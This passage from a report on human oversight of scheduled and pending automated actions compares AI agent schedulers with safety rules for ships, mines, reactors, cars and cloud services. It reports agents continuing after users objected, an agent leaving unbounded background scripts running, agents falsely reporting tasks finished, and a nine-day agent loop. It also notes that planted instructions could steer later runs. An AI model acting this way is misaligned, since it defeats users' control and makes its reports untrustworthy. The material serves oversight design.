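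A veto also has to stop the action. Researchers can make sure that it does in an experiment, but deployed agents are less reliable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, found that in 25 of 42 failures to stop lower-autonomy agents, the agent continued or even escalated after the user had objected. A better warning would not have been enough in those cases.

### Why not notify people about everything?

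If some pending actions go unnoticed, the simplest remedy is to send a message about every one. The experiments with AI agents give some idea of what this would cost. Suppose a supervisor receives 1,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and judges them as accurately as the people who used Hossain and colleagues' best prompt. The following figures are this reference's own illustration:

| Result | Number of requests |
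|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | About 8 |
| Harmful requests approved | About 2 |
| Harmless requests refused | About 140 |

At 33 seconds each, reviewing the requests would take more than nine hours, and only about one refusal in 20 would be justified. The supervisor would probably learn that nearly every request was harmless and start approving them faster, which would reduce false refusals but let more harmful requests through.

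User reports suggest that many people do not review what an agent is about to do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the files. Like other incident counts, these figures do not measure how often such problems occur.

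People can see so many approval prompts that they stop examining them, which many researchers call approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish work rather than growing trust. A program that learned from those approvals could therefore grant permissions the user never meant to give. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Some may be replacing routine approval with closer attention to actions that concern them.

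But the number of prompts cannot be the whole explanation. In Yan's experiment, people with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while those asked to approve every action saw 18, but the people with rules blocked fewer excessive actions. Fatigue may become important only with far more prompts. About two fifths of the actions in that experiment were excessive, and half of Hossain and colleagues' requests were harmful, so participants had more reason to stay alert than somebody reading routine notices.

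Neither experiment varied the share of harmless requests, so they do not show when adding notices begins to reduce protection. They do support making notices more informative before adding more of them. A system could also prompt only for actions that are hard to undo and put the rest in a list, but someone would have to read the list.

### How much time does a veto need?

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision took 38.6 seconds with the full log and 33.2 seconds with the best prompt. A 30-second window like the one in the drone experiment would therefore have closed before people had finished most of these decisions, even if they had started reading at once. Decisions made with the short prompt would have fitted into the window, but people approved more than half of the harmful requests it described.

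People can still follow an automated system's wrong advice when they have more time to decide. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, participants compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system that sometimes erred. They relied on it more when they had less time. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced their accuracy by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium pressure and 31.1% under low pressure. The differences between these figures were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition. Even under low pressure, most participants failed to overrule the system when it was wrong.

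Supervisors may also start responding late because they have not noticed a problem. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long drones waited for help from the same 12 participants. Problems the operator had not noticed accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. One operator left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before realising it had stopped following its plan.

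They used these measurements to estimate how many drones one person can supervise. Let A be the time a drone can safely run without attention, I the time the operator needs to deal with it, and W the time it waits before the operator starts. The upper limit is then

Number of drones = A / (I + W) + 1

If a drone can run alone for ten minutes and needs two minutes of attention, one operator can control at most six drones. An average wait of two minutes lowers that limit to 3.5. In the busier session, including the waits lowered the estimates by 36% to 67%, depending on the version of the schedule. The estimate fell by 36% even for the version with automatic firing. The automation had taken over some of the operator's tasks, but the operator still had to notice when a plan needed changing.

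None of these experiments compared a 30-second veto window with a longer one. Their results suggest that designers should measure how long people take to notice and judge a type of action before setting its veto window, rather than assume that a visible countdown gives people enough time.

### From seconds to months

None of these experiments followed a supervisor who was notified of an action weeks before it was due. The drone experiment tested a 30-second veto window and timelines covering the next 15 minutes. The cockpit displays showed changes that had just happened, and the AI prompts were for actions that would run as soon as somebody approved them. Yan's "day" was a simulation that participants completed in one sitting.

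The results may not carry over to such delays. A supervisor with a month to investigate is no longer limited to 30 or 40 seconds per decision, and forgetting matters much more. Olson's review notes that errors become harder to detect as the delay between an input and its effect grows, because people forget what they expected to happen. On long flights, a relief crew may also have to monitor the results of someone else's input. Over several months, the person who approved a change may move to another job, and the notice may go to an address that nobody reads.

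The hospital programme in which pharmacists reviewed expiring drug orders involved delays of days, but it did not isolate the effect of advance notice. Researchers could test that effect more directly by adding harmless decoy entries to a company's real list of scheduled deletions. They could notify all teams a month ahead, send some teams a second notice the day before, and count how many decoys each team cancelled.

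## Observation of AI agents that schedule later work

Many AI agents can schedule work for themselves, so their users already have lists of pending actions to supervise. These actions are less definite than those in the earlier examples. When UniSuper's term ended, only one thing could happen, and an armed autopilot levels off at a particular altitude. An AI agent usually stores a prompt, a written request to a language model, and the model determines the specific actions only when the run begins.

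### How an agent comes to act later

A language model does nothing between requests, so a separate program, the scheduler, has to store the prompt and send it to the model at the scheduled time.

The simplest arrangement is a cron job, which runs at set times, such as seven every morning. A heartbeat wakes the model at regular intervals to go through a checklist for anything that needs attention. With a self-set wake-up, the model ends each run by choosing when the next one will start. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, lets users leave the interval to the model, which picks a delay of between one minute and one hour. The delay is short if a software build is about to finish and longer if nothing is happening. Claude Code prints the delay and the reason for it at the end of each run.

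Agents can also be set to act when an event occurs. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved prompts that run in the company's cloud, either on a schedule or in response to activity on GitHub, a code-hosting site.

When Claude Code schedules its own next wake-up, the task list shows it as a one-time task, although that run may schedule another when it ends. Someone reading the list could think the work is nearly over when it may continue for days.

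### One cycle, from request to report

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services, files and other tools. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains how a repeated request becomes a scheduled job. For a morning summary, the cycle is as follows:

1. The user asks for much the same summary several times. The agent checks whether a job for it already exists and, if not, offers to create one.
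2. The agent states the task and the schedule in plain words, for example that it will summarise overnight updates every weekday at 07:00. The user confirms.
3. The agent calls the scheduling tool, and OpenClaw stores the job in a database. The job is now pending.
4. The agent runs the job once as a test and posts the result in the same conversation. If the test fails, the agent removes the job and tells the user.
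5. At 07:00 the scheduler starts the run, provided that OpenClaw itself is running.
6. The model receives the stored prompt and carries it out.
7. OpenClaw posts the result in the conversation and records the run in the job's history.

In step 6, the model may run without a person present. For isolated runs, OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, so its reply must be the finished work rather than a question. An isolated run also starts without the earlier conversation, so the model cannot account for an exception the user mentioned there if the stored prompt omits it.

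OpenClaw enables a new job immediately instead of leaving it disabled until somebody approves it a second time. According to its documentation, this is because the scheduler reports failures of enabled jobs, whereas nothing supervises disabled jobs and the default list hides them. This is a good reason not to leave jobs waiting for a second approval, but including disabled jobs in the default list would also make forgotten ones easier to find.

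### What silence tells a supervisor

When an OpenClaw heartbeat found nothing to report, the model replied with a fixed code that the program silently suppressed, as Shapira, Wendler and colleagues explain in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). At the default interval of 30 minutes, this could spare the user up to 48 pointless messages a day.

It also made silence ambiguous, since the model might have checked and found nothing, or overlooked something, or the heartbeat might never have run. According to OpenClaw, heartbeats in April 2026 did not create the records that other background tasks did. In July, OpenClaw still did not send heartbeat messages anywhere unless the user chose a destination, so a check could find a problem without the user receiving a message.

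A user can learn little from one quiet day. Suppose a working heartbeat has something to report on 1% of its checks, and the checks are independent. It will then be silent for a whole day 62% of the time, but for a whole week only 3% of the time. A broken heartbeat is always silent, so the user would need several days of silence before having much reason to suspect a fault.

By late November 2026, OpenClaw had replaced heartbeats with ordinary scheduled jobs that have a run history, according to its *Heartbeat migration*. A check with nothing to report still sends no message, but OpenClaw's *Manage automations* says the program records the silence as intentional. A supervisor can now open the history to tell a quiet check from a missing one. OpenClaw keeps this history for seven days, so the details of a monthly job's last run disappear about three weeks before the next one.

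### Two weeks with live agents

*Agents of Chaos* is the most detailed of these sources on what happens when people use such agents. Twenty AI researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents over two weeks in early 2026. Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, with an email account, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run any command. The researchers tried to make the agents fail so they could establish which failures were possible. They did not estimate how often failures occurred.

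The agents very rarely used heartbeats or cron jobs to pursue a goal on their own. They usually asked people for detailed instructions instead, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Software bugs also stopped many scheduled tasks from running, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. People then had to notice the failure and restart the job, or tell the agent to check its email. An update during the study fixed some of the bugs, but the agents still did not schedule work without explicit instructions.

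These failures were scheduled actions that never happened, a kind of failure that pilots are also slow to notice. Shapira and colleagues do not say how many tasks failed or how long each failure lasted, and they could report only the failures that somebody noticed. Their finding about initiative may already be out of date, because OpenClaw now instructs the model to offer a schedule when a user repeats a request. Its agents probably propose more scheduled work than they did in February.

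#### The loop that lasted nine days

The study's experiments on looping grew out of a false alarm. Two agents were replying to each other, and their owner panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop in four ways:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep checking for changed files until nothing has changed | The agent stopped after about three minutes |
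| Write the time of each check into a file and monitor that file | The agent started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete |
| Compare notes with another agent | The second agent mistook its own messages for those of a twin, but ended the exchange after about six minutes |
| Reply to each other's messages with a thought and a question | Two agents continued for at least nine days, and one created a cron job to check for new messages indefinitely |

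The owner stepped in after more than a week, but the researchers had started the loop deliberately and could read its messages on Discord, so this delay is not a detection time. The nine days show how long such a loop can last if nobody stops it. In the earlier false alarm, a supervisor watching the same kind of exchange made the opposite mistake, misunderstanding it and intervening quickly.

The two background scripts may be a more serious problem for supervisors. They ran as ordinary programs outside OpenClaw's scheduler, so a list of scheduled jobs would probably not have included them. When the user asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, the agent correctly answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to stop later. It then left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

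A spending limit would not have caught the long conversation either. The agents used about 60,000 tokens (the small units of text that language models process), or fewer than 300 an hour. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent system that limits scheduled work to 500,000 tokens and 20 runs an hour by default. Such limits can stop a runaway process from becoming expensive, but a slow one can stay below them indefinitely.

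In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent said it had deleted a secret sent by email, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox. A supervisor who reads only the message at the end of a scheduled run has no way to detect this kind of mistake.

### Limits in code and limits in prompts

Developers can write code that enforces a limit on an agent's later runs, or they can merely ask the model in a prompt to respect the limit. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) looked for this difference in twelve open-source projects, including AI companions that act as a friend or partner. They read the code and prompts but did not run the software, so their findings cover the agents' design but not their behavior.

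One of the projects, Letta Code, can store prompts for future runs. Its instructions tell the model to schedule one whenever it makes a commitment that goes beyond the current exchange. An agent's casual promise to look at something tomorrow could therefore become a pending action without the user asking for a schedule.

The companion program pulse has two ways of staying quiet. The user can set quiet hours or switch on a quiet mode, and the code then holds back the heartbeat that wakes the model. The model can also choose to rest when a heartbeat wakes it. The user sees silence in both cases, but only the first is a limit the user controls. Even when the model rests, pulse saves a short note about the period, which the model reads at later heartbeats.

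Other projects define quiet differently. Sentient, an assistant, holds notifications until quiet hours end. In dylan-heartbeat, the model has to produce an explicit marker to stay silent, and the program sends any other text to the user's phone. A message at three in the morning could therefore be a fault in one program and normal in another.

GAIA, another assistant, uses both code and prompts to decide whether a job should still run. Its scheduler checks a task's status before starting it, which is a form of revalidation. If an obsolete background run starts anyway, the model's prompt includes an instruction to stop without notifying the user, but no code enforces this instruction. When the model complies, it avoids the harm, but the user does not learn that an obsolete job was still on the schedule.

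Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own AI companions. One changed her agent's file access to read-only after it altered files and broke its own messaging connection. Another worked hard to connect an email tool so that her agent could write to pen pals without her having to read the letters. This is unusual among the cases of poor oversight because she could have checked the letters but preferred not to.

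### What users can see and cancel

The basic tools for supervising scheduled agents already exist. The table compares Claude Code and OpenClaw with Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes the record Hermes Agent keeps for each job.

| System | List of jobs | Next run time | Ways to stop | Automatic end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, tasks within a session | Yes, by asking the agent | Yes | Cancel the task or switch off the scheduler | After seven days for recurring tasks |
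| OpenClaw | Yes, but disabled jobs are hidden by default | Yes | Disable or remove the job | After success for one-time jobs; the next run also stops if the job's owner has been deleted |
| Hermes Agent | Yes | Yes | Pause or remove the job, or stop only the current run | After a set number of runs, if the user sets one |

A user still has to know what each way of stopping does. In Hermes Agent, and for recurring jobs in OpenClaw, stopping a run that has started leaves the schedule in place, so the user may be surprised when the job runs again. In Claude Code, pressing Ctrl+C twice to leave a background session does not stop a self-paced loop that is waiting there. The user has to press Esc first.

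OpenClaw also disables the jobs linked to a conversation when a user archives it, but deleting the conversation can leave them running without the discussion that explained their purpose. This resembles the inconsistent behaviour that researchers identified as a source of mode confusion in cockpits. OpenClaw warns users before they delete a conversation with linked jobs, but they may not read the warning.

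A scheduled job may run earlier or later than its set time. Claude Code staggers tasks so that they do not all start at once. Most recurring tasks can start up to 30 minutes late, and a one-time task set for the hour or half hour can start up to 90 seconds early. An early start gives anyone who waits until the last minute slightly less time to veto the task. Recent versions list the adjusted time, which is a more reliable guide than the time in the original request.

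### Which tasks expire

In Claude Code, a recurring task runs one last time after seven days and then deletes itself, so not every agent scheduler lets recurring jobs run until somebody remembers to cancel them. Anthropic says the purpose is to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. The seven-day limit also applies to loops in which the model chooses its own delays.

Those loops have a second, much shorter limit. If a run ends without either scheduling another or stopping the loop, Claude Code schedules one more about 20 minutes later. If that run doesn't schedule another either, the loop ends.

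However, the seven-day limit applies to tasks that were already fairly likely to end, since they belong to a session and closing the terminal normally stops them. But a session moved to the background keeps running. For work that needs to last longer, Anthropic suggests recreating the task or scheduling it in the cloud or in its desktop application. Cloud tasks continue when the user's computer is off, which makes them more useful but also makes the user less likely to come across one by accident.

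Hermes Agent can limit the number of runs, but the example in its documentation has no limit and has already run 42 times. OpenClaw stops a job if its owner has been deleted, which protects against one common cause of orphaned jobs but does not help if the owner is still there and has forgotten the job. Some agent schedulers therefore offer expiry, but users cannot assume that it applies to the jobs likely to last longest.

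Expiry also has a drawback, because a user who relies on a daily check has to notice when it stops after a week, just as doctors had to notice that an antibiotic order had lapsed.

### Why approval moves to set-up

In a live session, an agent can ask the user before it sends an email or deletes a file. During a scheduled run at three in the morning, there may be nobody to ask. The designer can make the run wait for an answer, which defeats much of the purpose of scheduling it, or let the user give permission in advance.

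When a scheduled run in OpenClaw needs approval for a command, it sends the user a request and waits. The user can choose "Always allow", which lets later runs of the job use that permission without a new request. This changes management by consent into a single approval followed by many unattended runs. For a job that runs every weekday, one approval covers about 260 runs a year.

Software development shows the same shift on a larger scale. Anderson (2026), in *The AI Codebase Maturity Model*, describes moving from a system in which agents propose changes and people approve them to one in which agents make the changes and people set policy and audit the results. He switched partly because agents had to wait for people to become available. He also warns against systems that produce proposals nobody reviews. He had used the fully autonomous system for only about a week when he described it,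 so his report explains the motive for the change better than its results.

#### Is a schedule easier to review than a session?

There is a good case for approving scheduled work when it is set up. A live session can involve dozens of steps, and each approval request interrupts a user who wants to finish. Hossain and colleagues found in an experiment that even a well-written request does not guarantee a good decision. A schedule can be one plain sentence, which the user can read without time pressure, show to a colleague and reread the next week. OpenClaw's test run also shows the user a real example of the output, and the program prevents an agent from giving a job more tools than the agent had when it created the job.

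Reviewing a scheduled job before it runs works well for deciding whether the job should exist, how often it should run and what it may use. It is less useful for judging a particular action, because the stored prompt does not contain that action. A user can easily read "Answer routine emails every morning" but can't tell from it which emails will arrive or what the replies will be. The Beanstalk founders had a similar problem, because the proposal they could read probably did not yet include its harmful code.

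The test run reduces this problem only for conditions like those on the day of the test. For example, a summary of Monday's messages cannot show how the model will handle an unusual message in March. OpenClaw's documentation therefore goes too far in saying that the schedule will produce exactly what the user approves.

The job itself can also change after approval. Claude Code users can keep the default instructions for a loop in a file, and any edit takes effect at the next run. An OpenClaw job that doesn't specify a model normally uses the agent's default, so changing that default changes which model runs the job. Outsiders may be able to plant instructions that an agent will follow in a later run.

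Lecture slides from UT Austin propose a stricter standard, in which an approval covers the exact effect the person evaluated and the system rejects the approval if the content has changed. This is practical for a single action, such as publishing one set of grades, but a recurring prompt can hardly meet the standard because its exact effects do not yet exist when the user approves it.

Brady's system checks scheduled work more strictly to compensate for the operator's absence. When the operator is typing, the system applies only fixed rules to the agent's replies, on the assumption that the operator will judge their quality. For scheduled work, it adds an assessment by a language model and a set of formal rules about the agent's conduct. It also displays a notice when a job starts, finishes or fails. Brady ran one copy of the system for 23 days and was its only operator, so the trial shows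 that the design can work but not that it catches more mistakes.

Reviewing a schedule is therefore easier than reviewing a session, but it covers less. It can replace many interruptions to ask whether the agent should do a kind of work at all, but unusual payments or deletions that nobody foresaw at set-up still need their own decision.

### How long detection and stopping take

None of these sources measures how long people take to notice a harmful scheduled run. OpenClaw records the error and notifies the job's owner when a run fails, which makes failures easier to notice. But if a run sends the wrong email without an error, somebody has to notice the email itself.

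By default, OpenClaw's scheduler ends an isolated run by a model after 60 minutes, a command after ten minutes and a script after five, even if nobody notices a problem. A recurring job stays on the schedule, however, so it can do the same harm at its next run.

A user who notices the problem sooner can make OpenClaw cancel the run by pressing Stop or by disabling or removing the job. Cancelling cannot recall an email the agent sent in the first few seconds.

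A run can also start commands that continue after it ends. OpenClaw lists these commands in the run history but does not wait for them to finish. Stopping the model does not necessarily remove what the agent has already set up elsewhere. For example, the two background scripts in *Agents of Chaos* could keep running without the model, so the owner would have had to find and stop them separately.

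## Design rules in force and what supports them

Some rules for ships, mine conveyors, nuclear reactors and cars give people a chance to step in while an action is pending, and a few software companies have set similar rules for their own services. Most of these rules specify a length of time, such as 30 seconds or 60 days, but few come with evidence that that length is right.

### A programmed turn at sea

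A ship's track control system steers the ship along a planned route and turns it automatically at each waypoint, so every upcoming turn is a deferred action. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, requires the system to warn the officer of the watch before a programmed turn and request an acknowledgement. If the officer doesn't respond, the system alerts a second officer. The ship follows its track whether or not anyone acknowledges the warning, because missing a turn could put it aground. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2025) sets out the tests for equipment subject to this standard.

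The second officer is the most useful part of the rule. On a ship, an unanswered warning goes to another person, whereas at Knight Capital nobody acted on 97 emails and the system had no backup recipient. But an acknowledgement shows only that somebody was there to press the button. Pilots in simulators often called out mode changes without looking at the display, and an officer could silence a warning just as automatically. The rule should therefore work better when an officer is absent or asleep than when the officer is inattentive. Equipment tests can't confirm this because they don't examine the crew.

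### A warning that lasts 30 seconds

Conveyor belts in mines can injure people who don't expect them to move. At surface mines other than coal mines, US federal regulations (eCFR) require an operator who can see the whole belt from the starting switch to check that everyone is clear before starting it. If the whole belt isn't visible from the switch, a system must give a visible or audible warning. The belt must then start within 30 seconds, or the system must warn again.

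The rule limits how old a warning can be when the equipment starts. Somebody who hears an alarm and then sees nothing move for several minutes may reasonably decide that the start has been cancelled. But the rule sets no minimum delay. The regulator's only explanation when it issued the rule in 1988 was that people need enough time to leave the dangerous area.

Longer delays create the same problem. A reader may forget a single notice sent a month ahead before the deletion happens, so the system needs to repeat it.

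The US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Program Information Bulletin No. P12-05* (2012) states that the rule also covers belts started by a computer, because an automatic conveyor cannot detect whether everyone is clear. The warning therefore depends on the belt's movement, regardless of who or what ordered it, a protection that UniSuper lacked.

### Eighteen warnings a minute

The same agency had earlier tried to apply the rule to belts that stopped and started all day. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's *Buzzi Unicem USA v. Secretary of Labor* (2007) describes the dispute over a cement plant in Oklahoma that burned scrap tyres. Eight belts carried the tyres to the kilns, and a computer started and stopped each belt as needed. The first three belts started and stopped about eight times a minute.

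In July 2006 a worker tried to hook a damaged tyre off a belt without switching it off. She saw the red sensor light that comes on just before the belt moves, and tried to get the tyre out first. The belt caught the hook and pulled in her arm, which suffered severe friction burns. An inspector then cited the plant because its belts gave no warning when they restarted automatically. The company tried three remedies:

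1. An alarm sounded every 30 seconds. Workers went home with headaches, and the president of their union warned that people might begin to ignore alarms.
2. Lights flashed constantly at each belt. The agency rejected them because the flashes had no connection with the belts' movements.
3. Lights flashed for five seconds before each movement. The company had to slow the belts and hire a consultant to change the program. Along the first three belts, workers now got up to 18 warnings a minute, and at night the lights temporarily blinded them.

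The agency accepted the third remedy, but a judge cancelled the citation the following year. He found that the rule did not fit belts that pause for less than 30 seconds, and that the constant warnings might have made the plant more dangerous. Another warning would not have helped the injured worker, since she already knew the belt was about to move.

This testimony comes from one dispute, in which the company and the union took the same side, and the decision gives no injury figures from before and after the change. The evidence is still unusually direct because the same people worked under three versions of a warning within about three months.

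None of the three would have counted as an alarm under the ISA-18.2 standard, because a belt moving as usual requires nothing from a worker who stays behind the guard. The standard also calls for plants to record, for each proposed alarm, what the operator should do, how long the operator has to do it, and what will happen if the operator doesn't act. Under its guidance, about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two is the most that person can manage. Eighteen a minute is 90 times that maximum, although a flashing light beside a belt demands less than an alarm in a control room.

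MSHA has since settled on a narrower test, last confirmed in March 2026. Its inspectors consider how long a belt stands still during its normal cycle. They require a warning before the belt restarts if people nearby could reasonably think somebody had switched it off and would expect a warning.

The test of whether an action would surprise someone is a good answer to the objection that warning people about every pending action would produce too many notices. A nightly clean-up that everybody knows about may need only a line in a list, while a deletion after a year of silence needs a message.

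### A reactor timer that acts by default

In some nuclear plants, waiting for a person to act can be dangerous. In an emergency, a boiling-water reactor's high-pressure system pumps water into the reactor vessel. If that system fails, the automatic depressurization system opens valves to release steam, which lowers the pressure in the vessel enough for low-pressure pumps to take over.

Two documents explain how it works: NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, from the US nuclear regulator, and BWR Owners' Group's *Evaluation of NUREG-0737 Item II.K.3.18* (1982), a study for the companies that run these reactors. The usual sequence is as follows:

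1. Sensors detect a low water level in the vessel and high pressure in the drywell, the chamber around it.
2. Another reading confirms the low water level, and a timer starts. It typically runs for 120 seconds, which is also the maximum.
3. If the water recovers, the timer resets itself. Operators can also restart it to gain time, or block the action altogether.
4. When the timer runs out, the valves open only if at least one low-pressure pump is running.

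The NRC explains that rapid depressurization is one of the most severe events a reactor vessel can undergo, so operators want to avoid it if the high-pressure system can still restore the water. But if that system has failed and nobody acts, the fuel may overheat, so the valves open by default. A designer choosing a default has to compare the consequences of the controller wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing, assuming that nobody is watching. Doing nothing is worse when a reactor is losing water, but acting is worse when it would delete a customer's only copy of its data.

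The 1982 study also shows how to choose the length of a delay. After the Three Mile Island accident, the regulator wanted plants to rely less on operators to open the valves by hand. The original system did not start in some emergencies because the drywell pressure stayed normal. The BWR Owners' Group compared eight designs, including the existing one. One added a second timer of about eight minutes, after which low water alone would start the original two-minute timer.

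The total delay of about ten minutes had to be short enough to keep the fuel from overheating. It also had to be long enough for a reactor that had failed to shut down to recover its water level before the valves opened, because depressurization during that recovery would do harm. The study left the exact setting to calculations for each plant. The typical plants the NRC describes now have a second timer of this kind, and their operators can block the action.

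These calculations are good evidence about water and fuel, but they don't show what operators can do in two minutes. The study says that in the emergencies without automatic action, operators have at least 30 to 40 minutes to open the valves by hand. It calls this more than enough, but doesn't measure how long people take. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) notes that observing, understanding and acting correctly in a crisis can take ten minutes. Two minutes may be enough to check one water level against a written procedure, but probably not to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, so the automatic reset is at least as important as the operator's veto.

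### Notice from a car

Some cars can propose a lane change or begin one by themselves, while the driver remains responsible. The original version of the regulation governing these systems, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), requires a system that proposes a manoeuvre to display it and wait for the driver's confirmation before starting. After confirmation, the system must check again that the path is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. This is the most explicit revalidation requirement in any of these rules. The system must also be off each time the driver starts the engine, whatever the driver chose on the last trip.

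Under the 2024 text, the car would give the driver at least three seconds' notice, where possible, before starting a manoeuvre without asking. A car at 130 km/h travels about 108 metres in that time. But the same text let a driver look away from the road for five seconds before the system had to demand attention, so a driver could miss a purely visual notice entirely without triggering a warning. Looking at the instrument panel counted as looking away, even if the notice appeared there.

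The rules have changed quickly since then:

- The section of the 2024 text on allowing such manoeuvres was still blank. A later supplement removed the references to them to prevent misunderstanding, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation.
- A set of amendments became binding on 26 September 2025, six months after the United Nations (2025) had notified the countries concerned and none had objected.
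- In June 2026 those countries adopted a further set, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports. If the same procedure applies, it can take effect only around the end of 2026.

The newest version lets cars overtake without the driver's explicit confirmation, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) by ETSC, a European road safety organisation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. This moves the rules from management by consent towards management by exception. ETSC objects that a camera can establish that drivers are looking at the road but not that they are thinking about it. The experiments on inattentional blindness also demonstrate this problem.

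Nobody has published good evidence that drivers can use the notice. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the responsible task force answered that each version added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The meeting's chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome, but nobody presented any, according to the record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

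GlobalAutoRegs reports that another amendment, due for a vote in November 2026, would require cars to prompt drivers to put their hands back on the wheel at least seven seconds before a motorway-like road ends. That is more than twice the notice in the 2024 text, but the two periods are for different tasks. Neither figure comes with a published test of how long drivers need.

### A key that stops working before it disappears

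Amazon's cloud stores encryption keys for its customers. Deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it permanently unreadable, so Amazon imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default), during which the customer can cancel the deletion. The key does not work during this period, and customers can set an alarm that goes off if any program tries to use it.

Most notices ask a person to predict whether an action will do harm. In this case some of the harm happens early, while the customer can still reverse it, and the failed attempt shows which program needs the key. How well this works depends on how often the program uses it. If the wait begins at a random point in the program's cycle, the chance of at least one attempt during the wait is:

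| Program uses the key | 7-day wait | 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 100% | 100% |
| Every 30 days | 23% | 100% |
| Every 90 days | 8% | 33% |
| Once a year | 2% | 8% |

A month without an alarm is therefore good evidence that no daily or monthly program needs the key, but almost no evidence about whether someone needs it to open an archive once a year for the auditors.

The waiting period also protects against attackers, because an intruder with a stolen password cannot destroy the keys immediately. However, a visible schedule can help attackers. They could learn from it when backups or security records will disappear, and Beanstalk's attacker knew exactly how long to wait before emptying the program. This risk justifies restricting who can read the schedule, but not hiding a deletion from the data's owner. A provider can also require a second person's approval before anyone shortens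 a waiting period, and notify the owner of every change to the schedule.

### Schedules that lapse and reminders that stop

GitHub disables scheduled tasks in public repositories after 60 days without activity. This stops jobs whose authors have lost interest, but it can also stop a finished project that still publishes a useful daily file, because GitHub checks for activity in the repository rather than use of the results. Some programmers avoid this with a tool that makes a trivial change every few weeks. The schedule then keeps running without anyone reviewing it, which defeats the purpose of expiry.

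Claude Code's seven-day limit for recurring tasks is stricter, but neither company has published how many forgotten or useful jobs its rule stops. The best evidence on expiry comes from the hospital studies, where automatic stop dates made long antibiotic courses less common but also applied to drugs patients still needed.

In June 2025, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates for websites, stopped emailing website owners whose certificates were about to expire. It said that most owners now relied on automatic renewal, that the emails cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, and that sending them meant keeping millions of email addresses. It advised owners who still wanted warnings to use an outside monitoring service.

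This was a reasonable decision for most websites. People learn to ignore emails reminding them to do something that a program will do anyway. If a renewal fails, visitors soon see a browser warning, and the owner can usually get a new certificate within minutes. However, the emails also served as an independent check on the renewal program. Without them or a monitoring service, an owner may first hear of a failure from a visitor. The announcement did not include figures on how many lapses the emails had prevented, so the harm from ending them is unknown.

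The same reasoning would not justify stopping notices before a deletion, because the owner may discover a deletion just as quickly but may not be able to repair it.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is more general. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Johnsen and Park describe the aim as allowing people to monitor a system and intervene to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Supervisors must be able to interpret the system's output, decide not to use it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. The article also requires measures to make them aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic advice.

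It normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, if a system identified the person remotely from biometric data such as a face.

Article 14 does not mention pending actions, notice periods or expiry. A developer could provide a stop button that halts the system immediately but leaves its scheduled jobs in place, much as stopping a run in OpenClaw leaves a recurring job on the schedule. The article does not settle whether this is effective oversight, though a regulator might decide that it is not.

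There is also little experience with it so far. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Seven requirements for a pending action

No single rule covers every way in which a pending action can escape oversight, but together with the earlier cases they suggest seven requirements:

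| Requirement | Closest existing rule or practice | Case in which it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| One list of pending actions, with the time, origin and owner of each | Job lists in AI agent programs | Background scripts that an agent left running |
| Notice tied to the action, whoever or whatever requested it | Mine conveyors | UniSuper |
| A named reader, and a second one if the first does not answer | Ships' track control | Knight Capital |
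| A veto window long enough to use | Reactor depressurization | The 30-second veto in the drone experiment |
| Revalidation at the moment of execution | UN Regulation 171 | DynamoDB |
| Expiry | GitHub's scheduled tasks | The nine-day conversation between two agents |
| Execution that somebody can reverse | Amazon's encryption keys | UniSuper |

The evidence is strongest for revalidation. A missing check caused the DynamoDB outage, and in Hossain and colleagues' tests, a check just before execution prevented most of one agent's harmful actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to require AI agents that operate ordinary software to revalidate. An agent's information about a window or file may be out of date when it acts, and even a short delay between looking and clicking can cause the same kind of error as in the DynamoDB outage.

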